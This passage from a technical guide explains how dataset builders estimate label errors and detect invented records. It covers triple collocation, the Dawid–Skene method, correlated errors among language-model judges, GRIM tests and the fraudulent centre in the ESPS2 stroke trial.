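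The method has the advantage, as *An automatized homogenization procedure via pairwise comparisons* explains, that nobody has to find a reliable reference station first. But it needs most stations to stay the same while one changes. If a weather service replaced every thermometer in a region in the same month with a model that read 0.5 °C lower, none of the differences between stations there would jump. The method also looks for sudden shifts, so a slow drift is harder to find and date.

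Critics have questioned how consistent the results are. *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* recounts an earlier study that compared five versions of NOAA's adjusted temperature data for Valentia Observatory in Ireland, all produced between 2011 and 2015. The shifts that the method found differed between versions, and none matched any of the four events that the observers had documented. Every version also missed a major station move in 1892.

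This is a serious problem for anyone who needs correct labels from Valentia, but one station is weak evidence of how well the method works across a continent. Some inconsistency is also predictable, because a new version can bring new data from neighbouring stations, and a shift barely larger than the noise may appear in one version and vanish from the next. Tests on data with known errors are a better measure of overall performance. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, ran many randomly altered versions of the method on such benchmark data. Good average results would still not make the date of any particular shift reliable.

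The criticism concerns adjusted monthly data. GHCN-Daily contains no such adjustments, and NOAA warns users to consider whether changes in systematic error matter for their purpose.

### Comparing stations with a forecast

If a station has few neighbours, its readings can be checked against a weather model instead. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Report on the Quality of Land Surface Observations in Region II (Asia)* (2026) compares air pressure readings from about 2,000 stations, taken up to four times a day between July and December 2025, with the agency's latest forecast for the same time and place. A station is considered suspect if its readings differ from the forecast by an average of at least 3 hectopascals (hPa), if the differences have a standard deviation of at least 5 hPa, or if at least a quarter of them are 15 hPa or more. For stations high above sea level, the agency also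 checks the height at which the air reaches a standard pressure, using separate limits. The report lists just over 30 suspect stations.

Averaging the gap between a station's readings and the forecast over six months is a good way to find a constant offset, but finding the cause takes more work. One Russian station's pressure was 8.5 hPa below the forecast on average, but after the station converted its readings to sea level, the gap was only 0.2 hPa. The barometer is therefore probably fine. More likely, the official list gives the wrong altitude for the station, so the agency calculated the forecast for the wrong height. At a station in Uzbekistan, the gap was nearly 7 hPa both before and after the conversion, which looks more like a badly calibrated barometer.

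The forecast can be wrong too. When looking for bad stations, the agency therefore also checks surrounding stations and reports from other monitoring centres, since an error in the model is likely to affect a large area.

Checking readings against a forecast becomes circular if the cleaned readings are later used to evaluate a forecasting model. Suppose every reading is correct and a model's temperature forecasts have a typical error of 2 °C, following a bell curve. A developer who removes each reading that differs from the forecast by more than 4 °C will discard about 5% of them, all from the days when the model did worst, and the model's measured error will fall to about 1.8 °C. An equally accurate model whose errors are independent of the first model's will still have a measured error of 2 °C.

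Weather models start each forecast from recent observations, so a faulty station can pull the forecast towards its own error, which makes its readings seem more accurate than they are. For evaluation data, it is safer to compare readings with those from neighbouring stations, inspect them by hand, and decide which to exclude before seeing any model's forecasts.

### Missed faults and discarded extremes

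Tightening a limit catches more faults but also discards more valid extremes, so the right balance depends on what the data are for. Dropping a few dozen real storms hardly affects a model of average rainfall, but those storms may be the most important examples in the dataset for a flood model. If a developer also removes them from the test data, the model's score won't reflect any failure to predict them.

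During the El Niño of 1982–83, the central Pacific became unusually warm. Durre and colleagues note that the quality checks on COADS, a major collection of ocean observations, rejected a significant portion of the warm readings there because the checks' limits were too tight. A model trained on the cleaned data would have underestimated how often such warm water occurs.

In a more famous example, NASA's software treated satellite readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as suspect. According to later accounts by NASA scientists who worked on the data, it flagged these readings but kept them. The popular version, in which the software threw away very low readings over Antarctica and NASA missed the ozone hole until British scientists found it from the ground, is largely a myth. In 1984 the NASA scientists noticed a cluster of flags over Antarctica from the previous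 October. They compared the readings with those of a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed a normal level of about 300, but the ground instrument was wrong. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985.

The NASA scientists had an interest in correcting the story, but they soon mapped the hole from the satellite data, so the measurements had clearly survived. They were delayed because it took time for someone to look at the flags and then work out which instrument to believe.

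Durre and colleagues recommend mapping flags by place and season for this reason, although a map alone doesn't show what caused a cluster. When they mapped the winter flags from their rain test, many were in the northern United States, where observers had mistakenly entered the depth of fallen snow in the column for melted water. The cluster over Antarctica, by contrast, reflected a real loss of ozone.

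## Estimating error when no source can be trusted

When NASA's satellite and the instrument at the South Pole gave conflicting ozone readings, the scientists knew that at least one was wrong, but not which. Scientists can't settle such a question with two sources unless they have outside knowledge, but they can with three, even if all three are imperfect, as long as the errors are unrelated.

### Triple collocation

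Triple collocation estimates the random error of three sources from many occasions on which all three measured the same thing. Stoffelen introduced it in *Scatterometry* (1998), his thesis on measuring sea winds by satellite radar. It uses the earlier equation for a reading, with *t* as the true value:

*x*₁ = *g*₁*t* + *b*₁ + *ε*₁

Sources 2 and 3 have the same equation with their own gains, offsets and noise. The variance of a series measures how much it varies, and the covariance of two series measures how much they vary together. Constant offsets affect neither. If the errors are unrelated to the true value and to each other, then

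Var(*x*₁) = *g*₁²Var(*t*) + Var(*ε*₁)

Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *g*₁*g*₂Var(*t*)

Cov(*x*₁, *x*₃) = *g*₁*g*₃Var(*t*)

Cov(*x*₂, *x*₃) = *g*₂*g*₃Var(*t*)

Multiply the first two covariances and divide by the third. The gains of sources 2 and 3 cancel, leaving *g*₁²Var(*t*), the part of source 1's variance that comes from real changes. The rest is error:

Var(*ε*₁) = Var(*x*₁) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) · Cov(*x*₁, *x*₃) / Cov(*x*₂, *x*₃)

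Its square root is source 1's typical random error, in that source's own units. Exchanging the subscripts gives the other two.

Three sources give six numbers (three variances and three covariances) for six unknowns: the variance of the truth, two relative gains and three error variances. Two sources give only three numbers for four unknowns.

The method makes these assumptions, most of which Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012) list in *Triple collocation*, a step-by-step guide:

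1. All three sources measure the same quantity at the same place and time.
2. Each source has one gain and one offset over the whole range of values.
3. The size of the random error doesn't depend on the true value. If it does, the result is only an average.
4. The errors are uncorrelated with the true value.
5. The errors of different sources are uncorrelated with each other.
6. One source is correctly calibrated. The error formula works without this, but correcting the gains and offsets of the others requires it.

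Because offsets cancel, a thermometer that always reads exactly 1 °C high has an estimated error of zero. The method also typically needs about a year's worth of data, according to Vogelzang and Stoffelen.

Stoffelen's own test covered one month, March 1995. He compared winds from ocean buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model, using 40,091 triplets, although these came from only 1,465 buoy measurements. The buoys had the largest errors, about 2.0 and 1.9 m/s for the two wind components, even though people often treated them as the truth. The satellite's errors were 1.9 and 1.6 m/s, and the model's were about 1.1 m/s for both.

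A buoy measures the wind at one point, while the model describes an average over a wide area, so the comparison counts a real local gust as a buoy error even if the buoy measured it correctly. When Stoffelen allowed for this, his estimates of the buoys' errors in measuring local wind fell to about 1.4 and 1.2 m/s. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide what the label should describe before estimating its error.

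The difference in scale also breaks the fifth assumption. Buoys and satellites both pick up small-scale winds that the model can't represent, so their "errors" are correlated. The remedy is to estimate this shared variance separately and subtract it from the covariance of the buoy and satellite measurements.

### What a shared fault does to the estimates

Suppose that sources 1, 2 and 3 have variances of 10, 11 and 12, and that each pair has a covariance of 9. The error variance of source 1 is 10 − 9 × 9 / 9 = 1. The same calculation gives 2 for source 2 and 3 for source 3.

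Now suppose sources 2 and 3 share part of their error, perhaps because they use the same faulty power supply. Their total errors are no larger than before, but the covariance between the two sources rises from 9 to 10.

| Source | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

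Source 1 hasn't changed, but its estimated error has nearly doubled, and source 2 now looks like the best of the three. The formula counts the shared error as real variation that source 1 missed.

None of the estimates looks suspicious. A large enough shared error can make an estimated variance negative, which is impossible and therefore a useful warning, but a moderate one produces no such warning. Six equations with six unknowns leave no information to test the assumptions.

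A fourth source allows a partial check on whether the errors are independent. If they all are, the products Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) · Cov(*x*₃, *x*₄), Cov(*x*₁, *x*₃) · Cov(*x*₂, *x*₄) and Cov(*x*₁, *x*₄) · Cov(*x*₂, *x*₃) should be equal. Suppose the fourth source is sound, sources 2 and 3 have a covariance of 10, and every other pair has a covariance of 9. The products are then 81, 81 and 90. The mismatch shows that the errors are not all independent, but the shared error could be between sources 2 and 3 or between 1 and 4. Determining which pair shares it requires knowledge of the instruments.

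The same problem can affect the evaluation of a trained model. Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, used triple collocation to score a neural network that estimates wind from cloud and water-vapour movement in satellite images. The other two sources were weather balloons and NOAA's existing satellite winds. The network was about 0.5 m/s more accurate than NOAA's winds in the water-vapour images, but less accurate in the long-wave infrared.

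Vandal and colleagues note that ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, is not independent of the balloons or NOAA's winds because it uses data from both. But they also trained their network on balloon measurements, so even though they tested it on different months, it could share the balloons' systematic errors and look more accurate than it is. The network and NOAA's method use images from the same satellites, so they could share errors too. The 0.5 m/s figure is encouraging, but its reliability depends on how small these shared errors are.

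### The Dawid–Skene method

A single error variance doesn't describe yes-or-no labels well, because a clerk might miss half the cases of a disease and hardly ever invent one. What the dataset builder needs is an error table for each recorder, showing how often that recorder gives each answer for each true class. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these tables when nobody knows the true answers. Their method works as follows:

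1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how common each class is, along with each recorder's error table.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each class for each example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each example by its new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the method multiplies each class's frequency by the probability that each recorder would give the observed answer if that class were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true class is fixed, one recorder's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's.

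Suppose three clerks read the same 2,000 patient files and record whether each patient has diabetes. Unknown to anyone, 1,000 do. Clerk A finds 90% of these patients, while B and C each find only half. All three wrongly record diabetes for 10% of the other patients. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

| Clerks who recorded diabetes | Files | Majority vote | Final Dawid–Skene probability of diabetes |
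|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 226 | Yes | Over 99% |
| A and one other | 468 | Yes | 96% |
| A only | 306 | No | 74% |
| B and C only | 34 | Yes | 74% |
| B only or C only | 212 | No | 24% |
| None | 754 | No | 3% |

The two methods give different labels to the 306 files where only clerk A recorded diabetes. Majority vote labels these patients healthy, but 225 have the disease. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote and raises their probability of diabetes to 22% in the first round, 30% in the second, and eventually 74%. It estimates that B and C often miss cases, so no diagnosis from them is only weak evidence that a patient is healthy. Overall, 90.8% of Dawid–Skene's labels are correct, compared with 83.6% for majority vote and 90% for clerk A alone.

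Dawid and Skene call the calculation "a slow but sure way" to fit the model, but it can't determine which class is which because swapping the class names fits the answers equally well. Starting from majority vote usually settles this if most recorders are better than chance. Outside evidence is safer, and *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels of a trusted subset with five annotations per example before estimating the rest.

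### When recorders copy each other

Suppose clerk C stops reading the files and copies B's answers. B and C always agree, so they win every majority vote. Dawid–Skene starts from those votes and estimates that B and C never make a mistake, and that A misses 23% of the cases and wrongly records diabetes for 39% of the other patients. It stops there because these estimates fit the data perfectly. Only 70% of the resulting labels are correct, although A is still right 90% of the time.

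Even with the correct error tables, the method would treat B and C as independent when both record diabetes and A doesn't, and would give a probability of 74%. The true figure is 36%, because B and C amount to only one report. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that share training data and prompts.

Language models can make the same mistakes without copying each other's answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Developers often use panels like this to score other models. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct label.

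The panel's majority vote was correct for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model for 71.8%. A simulation with the same error tables but independent votes predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their votes were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

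*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable answers that differ from the human majority's. But Kohli's simulation allowed for how much people disagreed about each pair, and that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap. The exact figures apply to these models and this kind of task, but they are still a good reason not to count nine matching answers as nine separate pieces of evidence.

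*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without the independence assumption, if the models' errors can be related in any way, their answers can only narrow the error rates to a range. A range is less convenient than a single estimate, but it often represents the uncertainty more accurately.

### Two tests in two populations

When only two sources are available, *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) replaces the third source with a second population. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, that the disease is more common in one of them, and that the tests' errors are independent for people with the same true disease status.

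Two tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so each population gives three independent numbers and two populations give six. The six unknowns are each test's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. With only one population, there would be five unknowns and three numbers.

Hui and Walter compared two tuberculosis tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory.

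This check offers limited reassurance because the 362 patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data, and they provide no information about false positives. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests look for a skin reaction to the same substance. If something other than tuberculosis causes that reaction, both tests will be wrong, and the method will count those people as infected.

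The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. People in a sanatorium are probably sicker than schoolchildren with the same infection, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) notes that a test's ability to detect a disease can depend on how severe the disease is. The same concern applies when a dataset builder compares two oximeters at two hospitals and one hospital has many more dark-skinned patients.

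### Choosing sources that fail independently

The most useful question about two sources is what single event could make both wrong about the same example. Two thermometers from different manufacturers can overheat in the same shelter. Two clerks can misread the same ambiguous form, and two databases can contain copies of one mistake. A different name or supplier is therefore weak evidence of independence, and a different method of measurement is much better evidence.

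*Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (2022) applies this reasoning to four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two detect antibodies, and two detect the bacterium itself. The study therefore allows the errors within each pair to be related but treats the two pairs as independent of each other.

Tracing each source to its origin also helps. An annotator who sees a colleague's answer before answering can't independently confirm it, so builders should hide earlier answers. Very different sources have a drawback too, since they may not measure quite the same thing, as with Stoffelen's buoys and weather model.

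A small set of examples with known answers can test whether two sources make independent errors. If each source is wrong on 10% of 500 such examples, independent errors would coincide on about five. If they coincide on 30, the errors have a common cause. That cause may be that some examples are harder than others. Comparing easy and difficult examples separately can help check this. Even if difficulty explains the overlap, Dawid–Skene would overestimate how strongly the two sources' agreement supports a label.

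## Checking records for invented entries

Comparing sources requires at least two, but someone who downloads a table of patients often has only the table and its publisher's description. A person who invented the rows could have invented the description too. The best approach is to check the claims an outsider can confirm, then look for signs of invention in the numbers.

### Questions about provenance

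*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should disclose about a clinical prediction model. Gibson and colleagues took from this list the nine provenance items they looked for in the two Kaggle tables. Four items in the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* deal with where data came from: the sources and the reason for using them (item 5a), the dates of collection (5b), the setting, including the number and location of centres (6a), and the criteria for including people (6b). The first four questions below correspond to these items, and the other four cover further points where a record can go wrong. The acceptable answers are all invented examples.

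| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the source, and why use it? | Discharge records from two named hospitals that treat most strokes in their region | "A confidential source" |
| When did collection start and end? | First patient 3 March 2019, last patient 28 February 2021, follow-up until 31 August 2021 | The date of the upload |
| Where, and at how many centres? | Four named clinics, with the number of patients from each | "Clinics in Bangladesh" |
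| Who could be included? | Every adult admitted with a suspected stroke, with the number excluded and the reasons | "Patients" |
| Who or what made each measurement? | Nurses, using a named model of blood pressure monitor | "Medical staff" |
| How did each example get its label? | Two radiologists read a brain scan, and a third settled disagreements | A column headed "stroke" with no definition |
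| What has changed since collection? | A list of every step, with the original file still available | "The data has been cleaned" |
| Who can confirm all this? | A named data manager and an ethics approval number | "The data is public" |

Each acceptable answer includes something an outsider can check, by asking the hospital whether it supplied the records or the ethics committee whether the approval number is real. Privacy rules often prevent a publisher from identifying patients, but they are not a good reason to withhold who approved the release.

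A detailed answer can still be false, so it is worth confirming at least one with someone other than the publisher and asking to see some original records. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of methods for detecting invented data, recounts that when a university committee wanted to check the data of Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist, he said it no longer existed because his home computer had failed. Such an explanation may be true, but a dataset builder who gets it cannot confirm the data and should look for another source.

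Admitting that a dataset's provenance is unknown doesn't make the data usable. Retraction Watch describes a paper that acknowledged it was unclear where its Kaggle data came from but still made clinical recommendations.

### Duplicates, gaps and variation

The simplest test of the numbers is to look for identical rows. It assumes that each row holds enough detail for two real people to be unlikely to share one. If *m* combinations of values are equally likely, a table of *n* rows should contain about

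*n*(*n* − 1) / (2*m*)

matching pairs by chance. With 5,000 rows and a million combinations, that is about 12 pairs. But if each row contains only an age from 1 to 80, a sex and one of 18 glucose values, there are just 2,880 combinations, and chance alone would produce about 4,300 matching pairs. Real values also bunch together, so an honest table would have even more.

A copied block of rows is much stronger evidence of invention than a single repeated value. If two unrelated rows have a 1 in 10 chance of sharing the same value in some column, the chance that ten successive rows match another ten in that column, in the same order, is one in ten billion. A table of 5,000 rows has about 12.5 million pairs of places where such a match could start, so only about one genuine table in 800 would contain one. This calculation doesn't apply to sorted tables or to readings that change slowly, because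 successive rows are then related. Since someone who copies a block may change the patient numbers or ages, it helps to search each column separately.

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, supplied his students and collaborators with data that he claimed to have collected alone. According to Crone and Green, three young researchers reported him after noticing anomalies in his datasets, including many duplicated rows. Investigators found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his own publications and ten students' doctoral theses.

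A reverse image search can check photographs in a similar way, and it can also find copies outside the dataset. Gibson and Barnett used one on a Kaggle collection whose creator said it showed 1,024 "different patients" with strokes. Retraction Watch reports that many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, another cause of facial drooping, and that some appeared more than once.

Missing values are harder to interpret. If 2% of the values in each of 11 columns are missing independently, about 20% of rows should have at least one gap. In a table of 5,000 people, that is around 1,000 rows, so a table with no gaps needs an explanation, which may be in the publisher's list of processing steps. The expected share of missing values should come from similar data, because a form that requires every answer produces complete records without any dishonesty.

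Invented values often vary too little, since people making up readings tend to stay close to what they think is normal. Suppose the systolic blood pressures at most clinics have a standard deviation of 15. If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of genuine samples of 20 patients will have a standard deviation between about 10 and 20. A clinic with a standard deviation of 5 is well outside that range. The test assumes that the clinic treats the same mix of patients as the others and measures them in the same way. A clinic that admits only people with similar blood pressures would fail the test even if its readings were genuine.

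Someone who invents data can give every column a realistic average and spread but still miss the relationships between columns. In real records, taller people tend to weigh more, and depression and anxiety scores tend to rise together. Crone and Green describe a method of collecting such correlations from published studies and checking whether those in the suspect data fall within the usual range. The method works only if the studies measured similar people in similar ways.

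### Digits and dates

If a scale reports weight to a tenth of a kilogram, people's weights should end in each digit about equally often. In 500 weights, each final digit should appear about 50 times. Suppose that 0 and 5 appear 82 times each and the other eight digits 42 times each. The usual test squares each difference from 50, divides it by 50 and adds up the results:

2 × 32²/50 + 8 × 8²/50 = 51.2

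If the digits were evenly distributed, the chi-squared statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so these weights clearly fail the test. But the most likely explanation is that someone rounded to the nearest half kilogram on some days. Favoured digits show that people didn't write down exactly what the scale displayed. They may have rounded the reading, or they may never have used the scale.

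The test also requires values that vary over a range much wider than the ten possible final digits. Blood oxygen readings mostly lie between 94% and 99%, so few end in 1 or 2 even in a genuine record. For data like this, it is better to compare one clinic's final digits with another's than to expect all ten digits to appear equally often.

Some dates are impossible, such as 30 February or a follow-up visit before the patient joined the study. Others are possible but contradict what the publisher says about the collection, such as appointments on a day when the clinic was closed. If someone picks 20 appointment dates without looking at a calendar, the chance that none falls on a weekend is (5/7)²⁰, or about 0.1%. But if the date column records when a clerk typed up the form rather than when the visit happened, weekend dates may only mean that the clerk worked on Saturdays.

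Benford's law concerns first digits. In many large collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit *d* is about

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

which gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. One way to understand this is to imagine a town that grows by the same percentage every year. It has to double to get from 1,000 people to 2,000, but needs to grow by only 12.5% to get from 8,000 to 9,000, so it spends many more years with a population that starts with 1. The physicist Frank Benford found the pattern in 20,229 values from 22 kinds of data, including river lengths, populations and death rates.

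Benford's law doesn't apply to most columns in a medical table. Nearly all adults are between 100 and 199 cm tall, so both real and invented heights usually begin with 1. According to Crone and Green, the test needs at least 250 values, which should ideally range from 1 to 100,000 without heavy rounding or cut-offs. It also fails for data that follow a bell curve, as many body measurements roughly do. Crone and Green conclude that psychologists could rarely use the test. It is better suited to invoices or town populations.

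Even where the law applies, detection depends on what kind of numbers people invent. In early experiments, the test did not detect meaningless numbers that volunteers had made up. It did detect invented regression coefficients, which describe how strongly one quantity varies with another. Crone and Green also cite studies in medicine, economics, accounting and biology that used the law to separate fabricated from genuine data.

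### Averages that no data could produce

A builder compiling a dataset from research papers may have only published averages to check. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether an average is arithmetically possible.

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question with whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that their mean answer was 3.47. The total of the answers must be a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 = 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so the reported mean is impossible.

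With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so someone who invents a mean without working it out has about an 80% chance of failing the test. With 50 people the chance is 50%, and with 100 or more it is zero, because every two-decimal mean is then possible. Averaging several questions per person has the same effect as adding people. If each of the 20 people answered five questions, there are 100 answers, and a mean of 3.47 is possible because it equals 347/100.

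One missing answer can also explain an impossible mean. If only 19 of the 20 people answered and their answers add up to 66, the mean is 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. A paper that fails GRIM may therefore have a misreported sample size, a misprint or a rounding mistake rather than invented data, but it is unsuitable as a source of labels until somebody finds out which.

A related method, SPRITE, looks for sets of answers that would produce the reported statistics. Suppose 20 answers on the same scale have a mean of 4.80 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The only possible set is nineteen 5s and one 1. A reader can then judge whether those answers are believable for the question, which would be hard to do from the two statistics alone. If the reported standard deviation were 1.2, no set would fit.

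Mo and colleagues point out that neither method catches someone who invents plausible rows and calculates the statistics correctly. Anyone who has the rows can calculate the averages directly and hardly needs GRIM, except to check that the rows match what the publisher reported.

### A false centre in a stroke trial

Running many tests makes false alarms likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging genuine data, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. An analyst therefore needs a way to combine the results, and a stroke trial with a known fraud provides an unusually good test of one such method.

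The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) ran from 1989 to 1995. It tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole, separately and together, on 7,040 patients at 60 centres in 13 countries. The patients had recently had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Centre 2013 enrolled 438 patients. Most were real people with the right kind of disease, but they never received the trial's treatments.

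In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (2021), de Viron, Trotta and colleagues reanalysed the trial's database using statistics alone. The analysts did not know which centre was fraudulent, what had happened there or how many records were affected. They ran 838 tests on each centre to compare it with all the others. The tests covered averages, variation, missing values, the number of reported side effects and visits at weekends, which the study didn't allow.

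Each test gave a p-value, the probability of a result at least that unusual if the centre differed from the others only by chance and the normal variation between centres. The analysts combined a centre's p-values using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. They gave less weight to tests that largely repeated each other, then used random resampling to work out how often an ordinary centre would have such a low mean. This produced one overall p-value, which they converted into a score:

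score = −log₁₀(overall p-value)

A score of 1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and each additional point makes the result ten times less likely by chance. Five centres scored above 1.3:

| Centre | Patients | Score | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more diseases, more severe bleeding and more abnormal test results |
| B (number 2013) | 438 | 4.14 | No minor side effects, very little variation, many missing values |
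| C | 15 | 1.55 | Unusual vital signs and laboratory results, two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More severe disability at the start, more complaints of side effects |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | More additional illnesses, half the patients dropped out |

The fraudulent centre ranked second. Centre A ranked first because its patients were older and sicker, so an automatic rule that deleted the most unusual centre would have removed genuine records and kept the false ones. With 60 honest centres, about three should fall below a p-value of 0.05 by chance, so the scores of C, D and E are not surprising.

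Pulse rates, systolic blood pressures and many laboratory results at centre 2013 varied too little between patients and between visits. The centre also reported that patients took their drugs almost perfectly. But it had too many missing values, so a checker who looked only for suspiciously complete records would have been misled.

De Viron and colleagues then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database to find out when the centre first stood out:

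| Share of the centre's data | Date | Rank among 60 centres | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 November 1990 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 7 May 1991 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 30% | 16 September 1991 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 5 February 1992 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 20 June 1995 | 2 | 0.00007 |

The centre crossed the threshold with 25% of its data, 13 months before the trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment of it in June 1992. The evidence was still weak then, because three other centres ranked higher and about one in 60 honest centres would have a p-value as low as 0.018. It was much stronger by February 1992, but that was only four months before the team's assessment began. The reanalysis also used a cleaned database, and errors in an unfinished database could have partly hidden the signal.

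Blood samples confirmed the fraud that statistical checks had led people to suspect. The trial's managers audited the centre in January 1993, and in June experts examined the amounts of the study drugs in stored blood, which did not match the prescribed doses. A later analysis of blood proteins indicated that all the centre's samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. The centre's investigator was convicted after a long legal process. The trial's final analysis excluded all of the centre's data, which made little difference to the results.

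Several of the study's authors work for CluePoints, which develops software for this kind of monitoring, and another works for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, so they have an interest in a good result. Keeping the analysts unaware of the fraud protects against some bias, but not against bias from choosing a trial where one large centre had produced hundreds of false records. However, De Viron and colleagues cite another group, led by van den Bor, that detected the same centre using a simpler method and only data from the start of the trial.

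One successful case doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms or misses fraud. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on using a trial's central data to find problem centres. Of the 21 that assessed how well their method worked, most gave little information on whether the concerns it raised were real problems.

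False alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clinics invent records, and a test flags 80% of those clinics but also 5% of the honest ones. It flags 16 dishonest clinics and 49 honest ones, so about 75% of the flags are false alarms. The test is still useful for deciding which clinics to visit, because checking 65 takes much less work than checking 1,000.

The method also depends on most centres having sound data. De Viron and colleagues advise using it only with at least five centres, and warn that it may miss problems if more than about 20% of the data is contaminated. The model estimates from the data how much centres normally differ, so if a dozen out of 60 centres invent records, their unusual data widens the range that counts as normal. The same limit applies to unintentional faults, such as the same miscalibrated device at every centre.

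A dataset builder can make similar comparisons between hospitals, clerks or annotators if the table has a column that identifies them. If the publisher has removed that column, it is worth requesting, even with anonymous codes in place of names.

### Groups that are too alike

Randomised trials allow another test, because chance alone decides which patients go into which group. Before treatment, the groups should differ a little in age, weight, blood pressure and so on. Someone who invents the patients may make the groups too similar. John Carlisle, who carried out the audit of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, developed a test of the tables that report these baseline measurements. If there are no other complications, the p-values for the differences between groups should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Too many values near 1 mean the groups match too well for random allocation, and too many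 near 0 mean they differ too much.

When Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials and combined the results by author, it picked out Boldt, Fujii and Reuben, who turned out to be serial offenders and have each had multiple trials retracted. But an individual table can fail the test for innocent reasons. The calculation may assume a bell curve when the data are skewed, and yes-or-no variables such as sex can't give evenly spread p-values.

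Another problem, and the focus of *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* (Proschan and Shaw, 2020), is that the variables in a baseline table are usually related. If two groups have almost the same average weight, they will probably also have similar waist measurements. Treating these as two separate coincidences exaggerates the evidence of fraud.

They measure how alike two groups are by converting the difference in each variable into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the groups. Then they add up the squares:

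*L*² = *Z*₁² + *Z*₂² + … + *Z*ₖ²

In an honest trial with *k* variables, *L*² averages *k*, whether or not the variables are related. Its variance is 2*k* if they are independent and 2*k*² if they are perfectly correlated, so with eight variables its standard deviation can be anywhere from 4 to about 11. A very low *L*² is much more common when the variables are related, because if one difference is small, the others tend to be small too.

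Proschan and Shaw calculated how often an honest trial would look suspicious if an analyst wrongly assumed independence and set the false-alarm rate at 5%:

| Correlation between every pair of variables | 10 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| 0.50 | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| 0.75 | 33.8% | 59.9% |

Assuming perfect correlation makes the test flag almost nothing. Proschan and Shaw suggest a high but imperfect correlation, such as 0.75 between every pair, when only the published table is available. An analyst with the individual records can estimate the real correlations and avoid most of the guesswork.

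Proschan and Shaw apply the test to a trial by Fujii and colleagues in which 24 dogs received one of three doses of a sedative. The table lists eight measurements taken before the drug, and in two of the groups they are remarkably similar. *L*² is 0.26, whereas an honest trial would average 8. The probability of such a low value would be about 0.001% if the measurements were independent, 0.55% if every pair had a correlation of 0.9, and 14% if they were perfectly correlated. Proschan and Shaw consider even a correlation of 0.9 unrealistically high, so they think the table justified further investigation.

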